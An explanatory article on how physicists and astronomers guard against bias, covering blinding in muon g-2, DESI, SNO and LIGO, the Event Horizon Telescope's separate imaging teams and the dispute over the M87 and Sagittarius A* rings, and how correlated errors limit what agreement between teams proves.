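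The analysts removed the clock's blinding only after they had completed and frozen every part of the calculation. The final result from six years of data, published in 2025, is *a* = 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 0.000000000148, or 127 parts per billion. It is about 10% more precise than the collaboration had planned, and it agrees with Brookhaven's result.

In 2025 an international group of theorists revised the prediction, replacing the part of the calculation that relied on collider data with results from large computer simulations. The new prediction agrees with the measurement. The group is still working on the collider data, which are inconsistent with one another. If the Fermilab physicists had unconsciously worked towards the 2020 prediction, their result would now conflict with the 2025 one.

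### Altering a whole catalogue of galaxies

In a large survey, many people run different analyses on the same data, so hiding the result of each one would be difficult. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping about 40 million galaxies and quasars from a telescope in Arizona, instead alter the catalogue that everyone starts from.

They measure each galaxy's redshift, which is how much the expansion of the universe has stretched its light, and use it to calculate the galaxy's distance. Sound waves in the early universe left a slight excess of galaxy pairs at a particular separation. They use this separation as a ruler. Its apparent length at different distances shows how the universe has expanded and how dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has behaved.

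Andrade, Mena-Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Validating the Galaxy and Quasar Catalog-Level Blinding Scheme*, explain that they leave the galaxies' positions on the sky alone, since these come from earlier images that the analysts already have. They change the positions only along the line of sight, and they also change the weight that each galaxy carries in the statistics:

1. They convert every redshift into a distance using a secret model of the expansion, then convert the distance back into a redshift using the standard model. Galaxies with the same true redshift all move by the same amount, and the ruler appears longer or shorter than it is.
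2. They shift each galaxy again by an amount that depends on how densely galaxies cluster around it, which hides how fast cosmic structure has grown.
3. They give each galaxy an extra weight that imitates a possible pattern in the fluctuations of the early universe.

The altered catalogue has to look like the map of a universe that could exist, so that tests on it also hold for the real one. Random shifts were unsuitable because they would have blurred the ruler. *DESI 2024 II* (2024) describes how the collaboration drew 1,000 random pairs of values for two numbers that describe dark energy, kept only the pairs expected to change the ruler's measured length by less than 3%, and picked one of those at random. The first data release measured the ruler to about 0.5%, so the shift could be up to about six times the uncertainty.

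Before relying on the scheme, Andrade and colleagues blinded a simulated catalogue in 16 ways and checked whether the analysis recovered the ruler length that each secret model implied. For one sample of distant galaxies, the ratio of measured to expected length, relative to a reference case, ranged from 1.000 to 1.012, and each ratio had an uncertainty of about 0.013. Most of the fits were acceptable, but one was poor, with a chi-squared of about 93 for 39 degrees of freedom.

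They then tested the scheme on real data without unblinding it. On top of the secret layer of blinding, they applied a second one with known settings, which they could add and remove at will. Different ways of fitting the doubly blinded data gave results that mostly agreed within 1 sigma. However, the second layer did not shift the answer by exactly the expected factor. Altering a catalogue is therefore not quite the same as adding a constant to the result, so the cosmologists have to rerun the analysis on the true redshifts to get the final answer.

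They used the same scheme for the second data release, which measured the ruler to about 0.24%. Andrade, Paillas and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the DESI DR2 Measurements of Baryon Acoustic Oscillations*, report that they unblinded only after completing a list of tests they had set in advance. They could not finish one part of the analysis blind, because calculating how the uncertainties at different separations are related requires knowing how the galaxies really cluster. They therefore fixed the procedure beforehand and ran it again on the true catalogue after unblinding.

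### Adding and removing events

When a measurement is a count, adding a constant to the result does not hide it if analysts can count the events in the file. Physicists at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory measured the number of neutrinos arriving from the Sun by counting the neutrons that the neutrinos knocked loose in a tank of heavy water. In the first phase, they found 5.09 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, with an uncertainty of about 0.6 million. For the second phase, they dissolved two tons of salt in the water to make the neutrons easier to detect. They did not want the published figure to influence the new one.

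They hid the true count by adding neutrons from another source. Muons from cosmic rays also free neutrons in the tank, so the physicists normally discard everything recorded within 20 seconds after a muon. This time they kept the events from a short part of those 20 seconds, and the collaboration did not know when that part began or how long it lasted. This added roughly as many neutrons as the physicists expected from the Sun. The added neutrons were real events in the same detector and looked almost identical to the signal, whereas analysts might have recognized simulated ones.

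Even after events are added, analysts know that the true number cannot be higher than the number in the file. An analyst who thought the count looked low, even with the extra neutrons, might search harder for lost events than for unnoticed background. The physicists therefore also removed an unknown fraction of all the events, between 20% and 40%. With both changes, analysts could not infer anything about the true flux from the count.

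Shortly before publication, they took out the extra neutrons, put back the missing events and repeated the fits. The result was 4.90 million, with an uncertainty of about 0.4 million, which agrees well with the first result of 5.09 million. The analysts could not have steered their result towards the earlier one, because they did not know how far from it they were.

### LIGO's fake signal

The LUX physicists also mixed fake events into their dark-matter data. At LIGO, a few people inserted a fake signal into the detectors themselves. A passing gravitational wave very slightly changes the lengths of a detector's two long arms, and a laser measures the change between mirrors at their ends. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes how physicists can imitate a wave by moving a mirror, so that the whole system responds almost as it would to a real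 one. They routinely do this to test the detectors and the analysis software. In a blind injection, only a small team knows that a fake signal has been added.

LIGO first tried this in an earlier run, with two secret signals. One imitated two dense stars or black holes spiralling together. It fell in a period of strong ground vibration at the Livingston detector, so a routine data-quality rule rejected it. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that the analysts compared it with accidental coincidences during similar vibrations and found those less significant. They concluded that they would probably have pursued such a candidate and ruled out the vibrations as its cause. A real signal could have been rejected in the same way, and the injection let them find out how they would handle it.

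In 2010 the secret team again imitated a merger, this time by coordinating movements of the mirrors in the two LIGO detectors and in Virgo, a detector in Italy. The analysts found the signal. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that noise would produce such an event less than once in 7,000 years, and that the analysts found no sign of an instrumental or environmental cause. They estimated that the signal came from a part of the sky including the constellation Canis Major, and nicknamed it the Big Dog.

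The collaboration knew that a blind injection was possible but treated the event as a potential discovery. According to *Gravitational Waves* (2012), the members wrote a polished article and voted to submit it if the envelope that would reveal any injection was empty. When the envelope revealed an injection, the analysts removed the signal from the data. They found no other gravitational waves and published limits on how often such mergers occur.

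The injection tested the collaboration's judgement as well as its software. Members had to decide whether to believe a candidate, rule out other explanations and agree on what to publish, without knowing whether the signal was real. Neither those eager for a discovery nor the sceptics could safely assume they were right. Some features of the fake signal puzzled the analysts, who later traced several of them to slightly out-of-date software that the secret team had used to create it.

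The exercise also took a great deal of time and effort. Biwer and colleagues report that LIGO made no blind injections during the first run of its upgraded detectors, when it first observed real gravitational waves, and did not plan to make any in future runs.

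## How did the Event Horizon Telescope keep its imaging teams apart, and did the ring hold up?

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) collaboration at first kept each imaging team from seeing the other teams' images. It let analysts see their own because astronomers can hardly make an image without looking at it, whereas KTeV's physicists could work without seeing the true value of their result.

The EHT is a network of radio telescopes on several continents. In April 2017 it observed the centre of M87, a galaxy about 55 million light years away that contains a black hole of several billion solar masses. Theory predicted that the black hole's gravity would bend light into a bright ring around a dark "shadow", about 20 to 40 microarcseconds across. Twenty microarcseconds is roughly the width of a human hair seen from 1,000 kilometres away, and close to the finest detail the EHT can resolve.

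### Why many images fit the same data

Seven telescopes at five sites, in Chile, Hawaii, Arizona, Mexico and Spain, observed M87 on four days. Each pair of telescopes recorded the same radio waves, and the astronomers combined the two recordings into a number called a visibility. It measures how strongly the brightness on the sky follows a pattern of parallel stripes:

*V*(*u*, *v*) = ∬ *I*(*x*, *y*) e^(−2πi(*ux* + *vy*)) d*x* d*y*

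Here *I*(*x*, *y*) is the brightness at each point on the sky, while *u* and *v* are the east–west and north–south separations of the two telescopes as seen from the source, measured in wavelengths. The distance between stripes is the wavelength divided by the telescopes' separation. At the EHT's wavelength of 1.3 millimetres, two telescopes 10,700 kilometres apart measure stripes about 25 microarcseconds apart. Telescopes closer together measure more widely spaced stripes.

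Astronomers could calculate the image by inverting the formula if they had the visibility for every separation and direction. But five sites form only ten pairs. As the Earth turns, each pair's separation sweeps out an arc of values, but the array made only 25 scans of a few minutes each on the best-covered day and seven on the worst, so most stripe patterns went unmeasured. Adding a mixture of unmeasured patterns to an image changes the picture but not its agreement with the data, so infinitely many images fit.

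The 2017 data have a gap that matters for a later dispute. The broadest stripes that any two sites measured are about 170 microarcseconds apart. Neighbouring telescopes at the same site measured far broader ones, but no pair measured stripes in between. The data therefore barely constrain the structure of M87's long jet of fast-moving gas on these intermediate scales.

The air above each telescope also introduces errors into the visibilities. It delays the waves by an amount that keeps changing, which shifts the phase of the visibility (the position of the stripes). Astronomers can cancel this error by adding the phases around a triangle of three telescopes. If the air above telescope A adds 30 degrees to the phase of the pair AB, it subtracts 30 degrees from the phase of the pair CA, so the sum, called a closure phase, stays the same. Closure amplitudes, which combine four telescopes, similarly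 cancel errors in each telescope's sensitivity. Using only closure phases loses some information, because five sites give ten phases at any moment but only six independent closure phases.

To turn these data into a picture, astronomers have to add assumptions, usually that the brightness is never negative and that the source lies within a limited field of view. The collaboration's imaging paper, *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019), acknowledges that a wrongly restricted field of view can produce false structure.

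### CLEAN and regularized maximum likelihood

Radio astronomers have used a method called CLEAN since the 1970s. The program calculates a "dirty image" from the measured stripes, treating all the others as absent. In this image, even a single point of light appears with false features around it, called sidelobes. Astronomers can calculate the pattern of the sidelobes from the positions of the telescopes. The program finds the brightest spot, records a point source there with a fraction of the spot's brightness, subtracts that point and its sidelobes from the image, and repeats this many times. Finally, it blurs the recorded points to about the resolution of the array.

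Between rounds of CLEAN, astronomers usually self-calibrate the data. They calculate what the telescopes would have recorded if the current image were correct, then adjust each telescope's estimated errors to make the data match that prediction as closely as possible. Then they make a new image from the adjusted data. The analyst chooses the starting image, how much weight to give each telescope, where CLEAN may place points, and when to stop. With few telescopes, a wrong starting image can persist through every round because the data have been adjusted to match it.

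Regularized maximum likelihood (RML) works in the opposite direction. The program starts with a grid of pixels, calculates the data that this image would produce, and changes the pixels to minimise

*J*(*I*) = Σ α χ²(*I*) − Σ β *S*(*I*)

Each χ² measures how badly the image *I* fits one kind of data, such as the closure phases. Each *S* rewards a property the analyst considers plausible, such as smoothness or having few bright pixels. The weights α and β set the balance between fit and plausibility. RML can fit closure phases and closure amplitudes directly, so it depends less on self-calibration. But the analyst still has to choose the rewards, their weights, the field of view and often a starting image.

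### Four teams, seven weeks

The collaboration thought collective bias was a greater danger for the EHT than for other arrays. The EHT had fewer sites than usual, nobody had made an image with such an array at this wavelength before, and there was no earlier picture of a black hole's surroundings to compare with.

Before the 2017 observations, the astronomers organised "imaging challenges". Participants made images from synthetic data without knowing the true source, then uploaded them to a website that compared them with that source and with one another. This helped them learn which features of an image were likely to be real.

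The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration formed four teams to image M87. Teams 1 and 2 focused on regularized maximum likelihood (RML) methods, and Teams 3 and 4 mainly used CLEAN. The teams were not allowed to discuss their images, or even which telescopes or stretches of data might be of poor quality, since a shared suspicion about one telescope could have biased all four images in the same way. Otherwise, each team could prepare the data and make its image as it liked. The teams also imaged other sources independently to test the procedure.

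The four teams worked from the same early release of the data from 11 April, the day with the most stable calibration. After seven weeks without contact with each other, they submitted their images to the website. The collaboration first used numerical measures to check that the images were consistent, and only then compared them by eye. All four showed a ring about 40 microarcseconds across and brighter in the south. The images differed substantially in the ring's thickness, its brightness and how the brightness varied around it.

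The images also differed in how well they fitted the data. The table gives the compact source's radio brightness in janskys. The last four rows give χ² averaged over the measurements, and a value of about 1 means a good fit.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | RML | RML | CLEAN | CLEAN |
| Compact brightness (janskys) | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Closure phases, early data | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
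| Closure phases, final data | 1.13 | 5.40 | 2.28 | 1.89 |
| Closure amplitudes, early data | 1.20 | 2.16 | 2.15 | 1.43 |
| Closure amplitudes, final data | 2.12 | 5.41 | 3.90 | 5.32 |

The four images fit the closure phases in the early data, which the teams had worked with, almost equally well. The collaboration later scored the same images on the final data, averaged over whole scans. Averaging reduces the noise, so smaller flaws affect the scores more. Team 1's image did best and Team 2's worst, although both teams had used RML. Team 1 had also assumed more than twice as much light from the compact source as the other teams had. When the astronomers allowed for an additional 10% error in every visibility, all eight scores on the final data fell between 0.46 and 1.36. Modest calibration errors could therefore explain most of the disagreement between the images and the data, and the diameter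 of the ring did not depend on which team had the better fit.

Separation kept the teams from influencing one another. It could not keep them from knowing that theory predicted a ring of about this size.

### Choosing settings on invented sources

In the second stage, the astronomers stopped working in separate teams and tried to rely less on expert judgement. They wrote three pipelines that made images without manual adjustments. One used CLEAN, in a program called DIFMAP, and the other two, eht-imaging and SMILI, used RML.

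To find good settings, they ran the pipelines on synthetic data from four invented sources:

- a ring 44 microarcseconds across
- a crescent of the same diameter, brightest in the south
- a filled disk 70 microarcseconds across
- two separate blobs about 32 microarcseconds apart

The researchers chose the four shapes because each would produce visibilities broadly like those of M87, including very weak signals at two particular telescope separations. They added a jet to each source, simulated the EHT's actual coverage, and included the kinds of errors found in real telescope data. Unlike with M87, they knew the correct image in each case, and in two of the four it was not a ring.

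The astronomers varied five settings in the DIFMAP pipeline. They tried four values for the total brightness, two stopping rules, six weights for ALMA (the large array in Chile), seven sizes for the area where CLEAN could place points, and three ways of weighting the data, for a total of 1,008 combinations. They tried 37,500 combinations in eht-imaging and 10,800 in SMILI, deliberately including values that they expected to work badly.

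A combination had to pass two tests. First, its images of M87 had to fit the closure phases and closure amplitudes with an average χ² below 2 on every observing day. For DIFMAP, the astronomers relaxed this test by allowing for a 10% error in each visibility. Second, its images of the invented sources had to resemble the true ones. They measured the resemblance pixel by pixel, then calculated how much blurring would make the true image differ from the original by the same amount. Averaged over the four sources, this blur had to be smaller than the EHT's resolution of about 25 microarcseconds.

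About 4% of the combinations were left: 30 for DIFMAP, 1,572 for eht-imaging and 529 for SMILI. For each pipeline, the astronomers made the main images of M87 with the combination that had done best on the invented sources. The three pipelines and four observing days gave twelve images, all showing a ring about 40 microarcseconds across and brighter in the south. The collaboration's final figure for the diameter was 42 ± 3 microarcseconds.

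Settings chosen for how well they reproduced rings might have turned anything into a ring. To check this, the astronomers left out one invented source at a time and repeated the selection with the other three. When they left out the disk, all three pipelines still produced a disk, even though two of the three remaining sources were a ring and a crescent.

However, DIFMAP's ring in the second stage partly depended on the rings that the teams had found in the first. CLEAN can place points only within a set area, called a mask, and the astronomers positioned DIFMAP's mask using the structure that the early images had in common. They varied its diameter from 40 to 100 microarcseconds, and nearly half of the surviving combinations used a diameter of 60, only a little larger than the ring. The two RML pipelines used a field of view of 128 microarcseconds instead of this mask, though they too started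 from a compact, round blob.

### A core and a knot instead of a ring

The collaboration published its calibrated data, and three astronomers in Japan used them to argue that the ring was false. Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022), in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, ran more than 100 rounds of the traditional combination of CLEAN and self-calibration. They let CLEAN place points over a much larger area, along the known direction of the jet. Their image shows a bright core, a knot about 33 microarcseconds away and a fainter spot 83 microarcseconds to the west, with traces of the jet extending to a few thousand microarcseconds.

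They blame the ring on the array's sparse coverage. The 2017 data contain no measurements of brightness patterns that repeat every 44 to 46 microarcseconds, and few near 42. As a result, a single point in the dirty image has sidelobes about 45 microarcseconds away that are more than 70% as bright as the point. An imaging program could mistake these sidelobes for real structure about as large as the reported ring. Since all four EHT teams used the same observations, keeping them apart would not have prevented this mistake.

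In support, Miyoshi and colleagues ran the DIFMAP pipeline on the M87 data without its mask and got a core with a knot instead of a ring. This is a good reason not to treat DIFMAP's ring as independent evidence, since the mask came from earlier images of the ring. But they did not test the two RML pipelines, which they considered too new and difficult to study.

Miyoshi and colleagues also produced a ring from simulated data for a single point of light, but they had first self-calibrated the data to the EHT's ring image. When they self-calibrated the same data to a pair of points, they got a pair of points. This shows that self-calibration can force a wrong assumption onto sparse data. The DIFMAP pipeline, however, starts its self-calibration from a single point, and when they ran it on simulated data for a point, it correctly returned a point. It did make other mistakes in their tests, such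 as losing the faint knot in 11 out of 12 simulations of a core with a knot, but that is a different failure from inventing a ring.

The two images fit the closure phases about equally well. For the first two days, the typical mismatch was 40.5 degrees for the core and knot and 38.5 degrees for the ring. For the last two days, it was 43.2 degrees for the core and knot and 43.7 degrees for the ring. The core-and-knot image fits the visibility amplitudes better, but Miyoshi and colleagues had first adjusted those amplitudes to their own image. They acknowledge that the comparison therefore tests only internal consistency, and that a bright spot at the edge of their final image is not real.

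The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration replied in *Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data* that the criticism rests on a flawed understanding of its data and methods. It says that the ring appears under a broad range of assumptions, including different fields of view, and that the 2017 data cannot constrain the large-scale jet. It also points to four reanalyses by other groups that recovered the ring.

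The four reanalyses addressed different questions. *Variable structures in M87\** (Arras et al., 2022) reconstructed the four observing days together, allowing the source to change between them. *How narrow is the M87\* ring?* (Lockhart and Gralla, 2022) examined the width of the ring and the statistical treatment of the closure data. *Reproducibility of the First Image of a Black Hole* (Patel et al., 2022) examined whether the published result could be reproduced, which is a narrower question than whether another method would find a ring.

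The fourth, *Hybrid mapping of the Black Hole Shadow in M87* (Carilli and Thyagarajan, 2021), bears most directly on the dispute. It used the same traditional approach as Miyoshi and colleagues to test how the starting image in self-calibration affects the final one. Carilli and Thyagarajan tried a series of generic starting images, following the same steps each time and keeping in mind that they might be biased towards the published result. According to the collaboration, they recovered the ring. A later paper co-authored by Thyagarajan cites the same work as evidence that the image is sensitive to the starting model. Both descriptions can be true if reasonable starting images produce a ring whose details vary.

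Miyoshi and colleagues did not withdraw their objection. In a follow-up, *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2024), they compared their image with observations at a longer wavelength.

### Different telescopes, the same diameter

All these reanalyses used the 2017 observations, so they all had the same gaps in coverage. The Greenland Telescope joined the array in 2018, which added new separations between telescopes, so the 2018 observations had different gaps and therefore a different pattern of sidelobes. If the sidelobes had determined the ring's diameter, the diameter would probably have changed.

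The ring's diameter stayed almost the same between 2017 and 2018. *Horizon-scale variability of M87\* from 2017–2021 EHT observations* (Akiyama, Albentosa-Ruíz and colleagues, 2025) gives a 2018 diameter of 42 microarcseconds, with an uncertainty of 2 upwards and 3 downwards. *Origin of the ring ellipticity in the black hole images of M87\** (2025) gives 43.3 for the same year, which is within that uncertainty. The brightest part of the ring had moved about 30 degrees anticlockwise. Simulations of gas falling into a black hole had predicted that the bright side would move while the diameter stayed fixed.

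The 2021 array added telescopes in France and at Kitt Peak in Arizona but lacked the one in Mexico. The EHT astronomers used two calibration pipelines and seven imaging programs. Akiyama and colleagues compared the three years and found that the ring's diameter persisted at 43.9 ± 0.6 microarcseconds. The additional telescopes partly filled the gap at intermediate scales and gave the EHT its first constraints on the jet outside the ring. Miyoshi and colleagues had reason to expect emission there, but the 2017 array was poorly suited to imaging it.

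The EHT collaboration made all these measurements itself. A group in Australia has since tested the ring with a method that avoids most of the disputed choices. Lai, Thyagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Independent interferometric observable confirms black hole shadow in M87\**, trained an image-generating program on pictures unrelated to astronomy. To reconstruct M87, the program uses only quantities in which the telescopes' errors cancel, as they do in closure phases. It needs no self-calibration, starting image or hand-tuned weights.

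They applied the program to eight days of observations from 2017, 2018 and 2021, using fields of view 128, 225 and 450 microarcseconds wide. The two larger fields are well beyond the 120 microarcseconds at which, according to Miyoshi and colleagues, a single elongated bright spot should fit better than a ring. The program still produced a ring, with a diameter of 42.2 ± 1.5 microarcseconds. When Lai and colleagues instead fitted simple geometric shapes directly to the data, they got a diameter of 42.3 ± 1.1 microarcseconds.

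They did find some support for the critics. On days with poor coverage or noisy data, the ring was sometimes less clear, and they think this may explain why Miyoshi and colleagues found that the image from 5 April 2017 depended on the field of view. On the best day of each year, the dependence disappeared. They also confirmed that eht-imaging is sensitive to its starting image. When they began with a blob 80 to 120 microarcseconds wide instead of 40, the final image contained repeated false copies of the source.

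This was not a blind test, because Thyagarajan had worked on the earlier reanalysis and the whole group knew what the published image looked like. But their method left few decisions that this knowledge could have influenced. Together with the 2018 and 2021 observations, their result makes it very unlikely that the 2017 coverage created a false ring.

The ring's thickness is still uncertain. The four teams disagreed about it in the first stage, and *Black hole mimickers* (2025) gives only an upper limit of half the diameter, which depends on the imaging method. Lai and colleagues found that the measured width and the darkness of the centre vary so much between methods that these measurements probably do not describe the source itself.

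### Sagittarius A\*

The EHT had also observed Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, in April 2017. It has about four million times the mass of the Sun, and its shadow should be about 50 microarcseconds across, slightly larger than M87's. But it is much harder to image. Gas between the Earth and the galactic centre blurs the radio waves. The source also changes within minutes to hours, while the EHT needs most of a night to collect enough visibilities for an image, and the usual method assumes the source stays the same throughout.

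In the second half of 2019, the collaboration again began with separate teams, this time five. *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results III* (2023) reports that all five found a feature about 50 microarcseconds across but disagreed about its shape. Many of their images contained a ring, though its bright parts appeared in different places. Some teams also obtained ringless images that fitted the data reasonably well.

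The astronomers learned from the disagreement that several shapes could fit the data, and they designed the next stage with that in mind. Their seven invented sources were three kinds of ring, one of them with a bright spot circling every 30 minutes, and four shapes without a ring: a round disk, an elliptical disk, a single point and a pair of points. They chose the last two because some of the teams' images had looked like that. They made all the sources flicker about as much as Sagittarius A\* does. They also increased the uncertainty of each visibility, so that the programs would not fit a single still image to every fluctuation during the night.

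They then tried 174,720 combinations of settings in the same three pipelines and kept 9,983 for 7 April, the day with the best coverage. This time a combination had to reach the required score on every invented source, not just on average, but the astronomers lowered that score by 5% because they were making still images of a changing object. They also used a fourth program, Themis, which calculates a range of probable images.

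The resulting images fell into four groups. Three groups showed a ring, with the brightest part in a different place in each group. The fourth group was much smaller and showed various shapes without a ring. The published picture is an average over the four groups. *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. I* (2023) gives the ring's diameter as 51.8 ± 2.3 microarcseconds. The data do not establish which side of the ring is brightest, so the three bright spots in the published picture deserve much less confidence than the ring.

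Only 2% of the images had no ring. This percentage is not the probability that the ring is false, because it depends on which settings the astronomers tried. Another reasonable selection of settings would have given a different percentage.

Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2024), in *An Independent Hybrid Imaging of Sgr A\**, raised much the same objection as they had for M87. The strongest sidelobes in the Sagittarius A\* data lie 49.09 microarcseconds from the main peak, close to the collaboration's estimate of 48.7 ± 7 for the shadow's diameter. They obtained an image stretched from east to west and brighter in the east, which they interpret as part of a disk of gas rotating at nearly 60% of the speed of light. Their image fits the visibility amplitudes about twice as well as the EHT's ring does, and the closure quantities about equally well. They also object that the collaboration preferred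 the ring because it appeared most often among the images, not because it fitted the data best.

In *Response to An Independent Analysis of EHTC Imaging of Sgr A\**, the EHT astronomers reply that they selected all their images for consistency with the data before counting how many had rings. They say that Miyoshi and colleagues biased their own image by self-calibrating to a single point, and produced rings from test data only by first calibrating the data to a ring. They also criticise Miyoshi's team for presenting one image when many fit the data.

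Their most serious criticism is that Miyoshi and colleagues ignored the changes in the source during the night. This is slightly overstated, because Miyoshi's team used data that the collaboration had already corrected for changes in total brightness. That correction would be enough if the whole source brightened and faded evenly, but it doesn't account for changes in shape. A program that treats those changes as fixed structure will fit the data too closely, so the better fit to the amplitudes is weak evidence for the elongated image.

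The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration says it has not completely ruled out other shapes. *Synthetic gravitational lens image of the Sagittarius A\* black hole* (2026), which uses the published picture as its main reference, notes that the result depends somewhat on the imaging settings and leaves several questions open. Both sides in the dispute rely on observations from April 2017. The collaboration checked its result against a second night, 6 April, but coverage was poorer and far fewer combinations of settings passed the tests. For M87, the best answer to the sidelobe objection came from observing again with a different set of telescopes. Neither side has used such a comparison for Sagittarius A\*.

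## How much does agreement between separate teams prove?

Agreement between separate teams is strong evidence only if the teams were unlikely to make the same mistake, and keeping them apart does not ensure this. The four separate teams that first imaged the black hole in M87 all produced a ring, but they all worked from the same observations, so an error in the data could have affected all four images.

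### No contact, different methods, different errors

When scientists call teams "independent," they may mean that the teams had no contact until they submitted their results, that they used different methods, or that their errors have different causes. Agreement on a wrong answer is improbable only in the last case, when a mistake by one team does not make another team more likely to make the same mistake.

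Suppose four people measure the length of a room without talking to one another, but all use the same tape measure, which has stretched by 1%. All four get an answer about 1% too short. If two of them instead measure the width and the diagonal and calculate the length from those, their answer is still about 1% too short, even though their method is different. They would need another tape to find the error.

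A collaboration can forbid contact between teams and assign them different methods, but it cannot ensure that their errors have different causes, because it does not know all the causes. *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results III* acknowledges that members of its five separate teams already knew from earlier work which data were problematic. If they were wrong about any of those data, the mistake could have affected all five sets of images.

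People can also make the same choices because they learned them in the same place. In *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, several epidemiologists analysed the same data. Only two used a particular regression model, and both worked at the same institute. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2024) raises this possibility for the M87 teams, whose members may have had similar training and careers. It also notes that a trained astronomer could recognise signs of a ring in the calibrated data before making any image. Members of different teams could therefore have formed the same expectation without communicating.

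### What four correlated estimates are worth

Statisticians describe how far two teams share their errors with a correlation, *r*. If *r* is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if *r* is 1, they are identical. Suppose that *n* teams each produce an estimate with the same uncertainty σ, and that every pair of teams has the same error correlation. The uncertainty of their average, squared, is

σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

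With *m* fully independent teams, it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the *n* correlated ones are worth:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

For four teams with *r* = 0.5, this is 4/2.5, or 1.6.

| Number of teams | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| Ceiling | none | 2 | 1.11 |

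*m* cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many teams the collaboration adds. Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) derives limits of this kind for estimates with correlated errors, and *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same ceiling for combined expert probabilities. Even a weak correlation matters when there are many estimates. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) gives the example of *r* = 0.1, where 100 trials and 1,000 trials both provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones.

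The ceiling exists because averaging reduces only the errors that differ between teams. Suppose each team's estimate has an uncertainty of 10 units. Averaging four independent estimates would reduce that to 5. If the correlation between the teams' errors is *r* = 0.5, half of the squared uncertainty comes from a shared cause, and the average has an uncertainty of 7.9. With *r* = 0.9, it is 9.6, only slightly below the 10 units for a single team.

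Teams whose errors are correlated also agree more closely. In the same example, two independent teams would typically differ by about 14 units, but two teams with *r* = 0.9 would differ by only 4.5. A reader who judges the result by how well the teams agree will therefore trust it more when the additional teams contributed almost nothing. A collaboration can't estimate *r* from the agreement itself. It has to give the teams problems with known answers, as the EHT did in its imaging challenges, and see whether they make similar errors.

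Teams that analyse the same data always share its chance scatter. The muon g−2 collaboration combined seven analyses of its muon data, but this could not make up for the limited number of muons it recorded. Physicists assign extra teams to find mistakes in the analysis, not to reduce statistical uncertainty, so the important correlation is between the teams' mistakes.

### A shared error in a yes-or-no question

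Many results are closer to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an image contains a ring, than to a number. Suppose four teams answer such a question and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the probability that all four are wrong is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a shared error, such as a faulty calibration, that makes every team wrong. Each team is still wrong 10% of the time overall, so in the remaining 95% of cases it must make its own mistake about 5.3% of the time. The probability that all four are wrong is then

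0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁴ ≈ 0.05

The probability that all four teams are wrong is now 500 times as high as it would be if their errors were unrelated, although no individual team has become less reliable. If the four teams agree, the probability that they are all wrong is about 6%, compared with 0.015% for unrelated errors. Using four teams instead of one has quadrupled the work and, when they agree, reduced the risk of a wrong answer from 10% to 6%.

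Adding more teams eventually makes unanimity less reassuring. If twenty such teams all give the same answer, the probability that they are wrong is 13%, higher than for one team alone. Teams with a shared error would always agree, but without one, all twenty would agree only about a third of the time, because at least one would usually make its own mistake. The exact figures depend on the invented 5%, but a collaboration that wants to lower the risk further has to look for possible shared causes of error, since another team with the same calibration would not help.

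### The argument from coincidence

Philosophers of science call a result robust if varied tests or lines of evidence converge on it. Their standard example is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin argued that atoms must be real because very different kinds of measurement gave consistent values for this number. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls this an argument from coincidence. Any one method might be faulty, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if several separate methods all produced the same wrong number.

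Doboszewski and Elder think that confidence in the M87 ring rests on agreement between separate analyses. They draw on the philosopher Kent Staley, who distinguishes the strength of evidence from its security. Strength is how well the data support a conclusion if all the background assumptions hold. Security is how well that support would survive if one of the assumptions failed. Agreement between analyses with different assumptions makes the result more secure, because it no longer depends on any single assumption.

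According to Staley, agreement adds nothing if one of the methods would have given the same answer anyway, for example if an imaging program turned almost any data into a ring. It also adds little if the methods rely on the same false assumption. He therefore also requires that the methods give different answers when the thing they are looking for is absent. The EHT's pipelines met this requirement for the invented sources, since they produced disks from disk data.

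The main objection is that shared assumptions can explain agreement just as well as truth can. *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (Galison, Doboszewski and colleagues, 2023) discusses an example from simulations of dark matter, the invisible matter that surrounds galaxies. The simulations agree that its density rises steeply towards a galaxy's centre, although observations suggest otherwise. Baushev and colleagues argue that this agreement is a numerical artefact of the way all such simulations calculate. If so, further simulations of the same type would agree for the same reason.

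Cartwright has a more general objection to relying on agreement between theoretical models rather than experiments. Competing models of one system often contradict each other, so at most one can be correct. She does not see why agreement among several false models should count as evidence. Orzack and Sober similarly argue that agreement guarantees a result only if scientists already know that one of the models is true.

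Galina Weinstein, a historian and philosopher of physics, applied this argument to the EHT. Three imaging pipelines may all produce a ring, but a fourth might produce an image without a shadow, and the fourth might be correct. Miyoshi and colleagues in effect supplied a fourth pipeline, which produced a core and a knot from the same data.

Doboszewski and Elder reply that an imaging program is more like an instrument than a model. It does not describe M87, so it cannot be true or false of it. The same program can reconstruct disks, rings and snowmen, and astronomers can test how well it reconstructs them. Doboszewski and Elder also cite the philosopher Corey Dethier, who argues that even a model, though simplified, can be reliable for a particular purpose without being true in every respect. If so, scientists can vary models much as they vary instruments.

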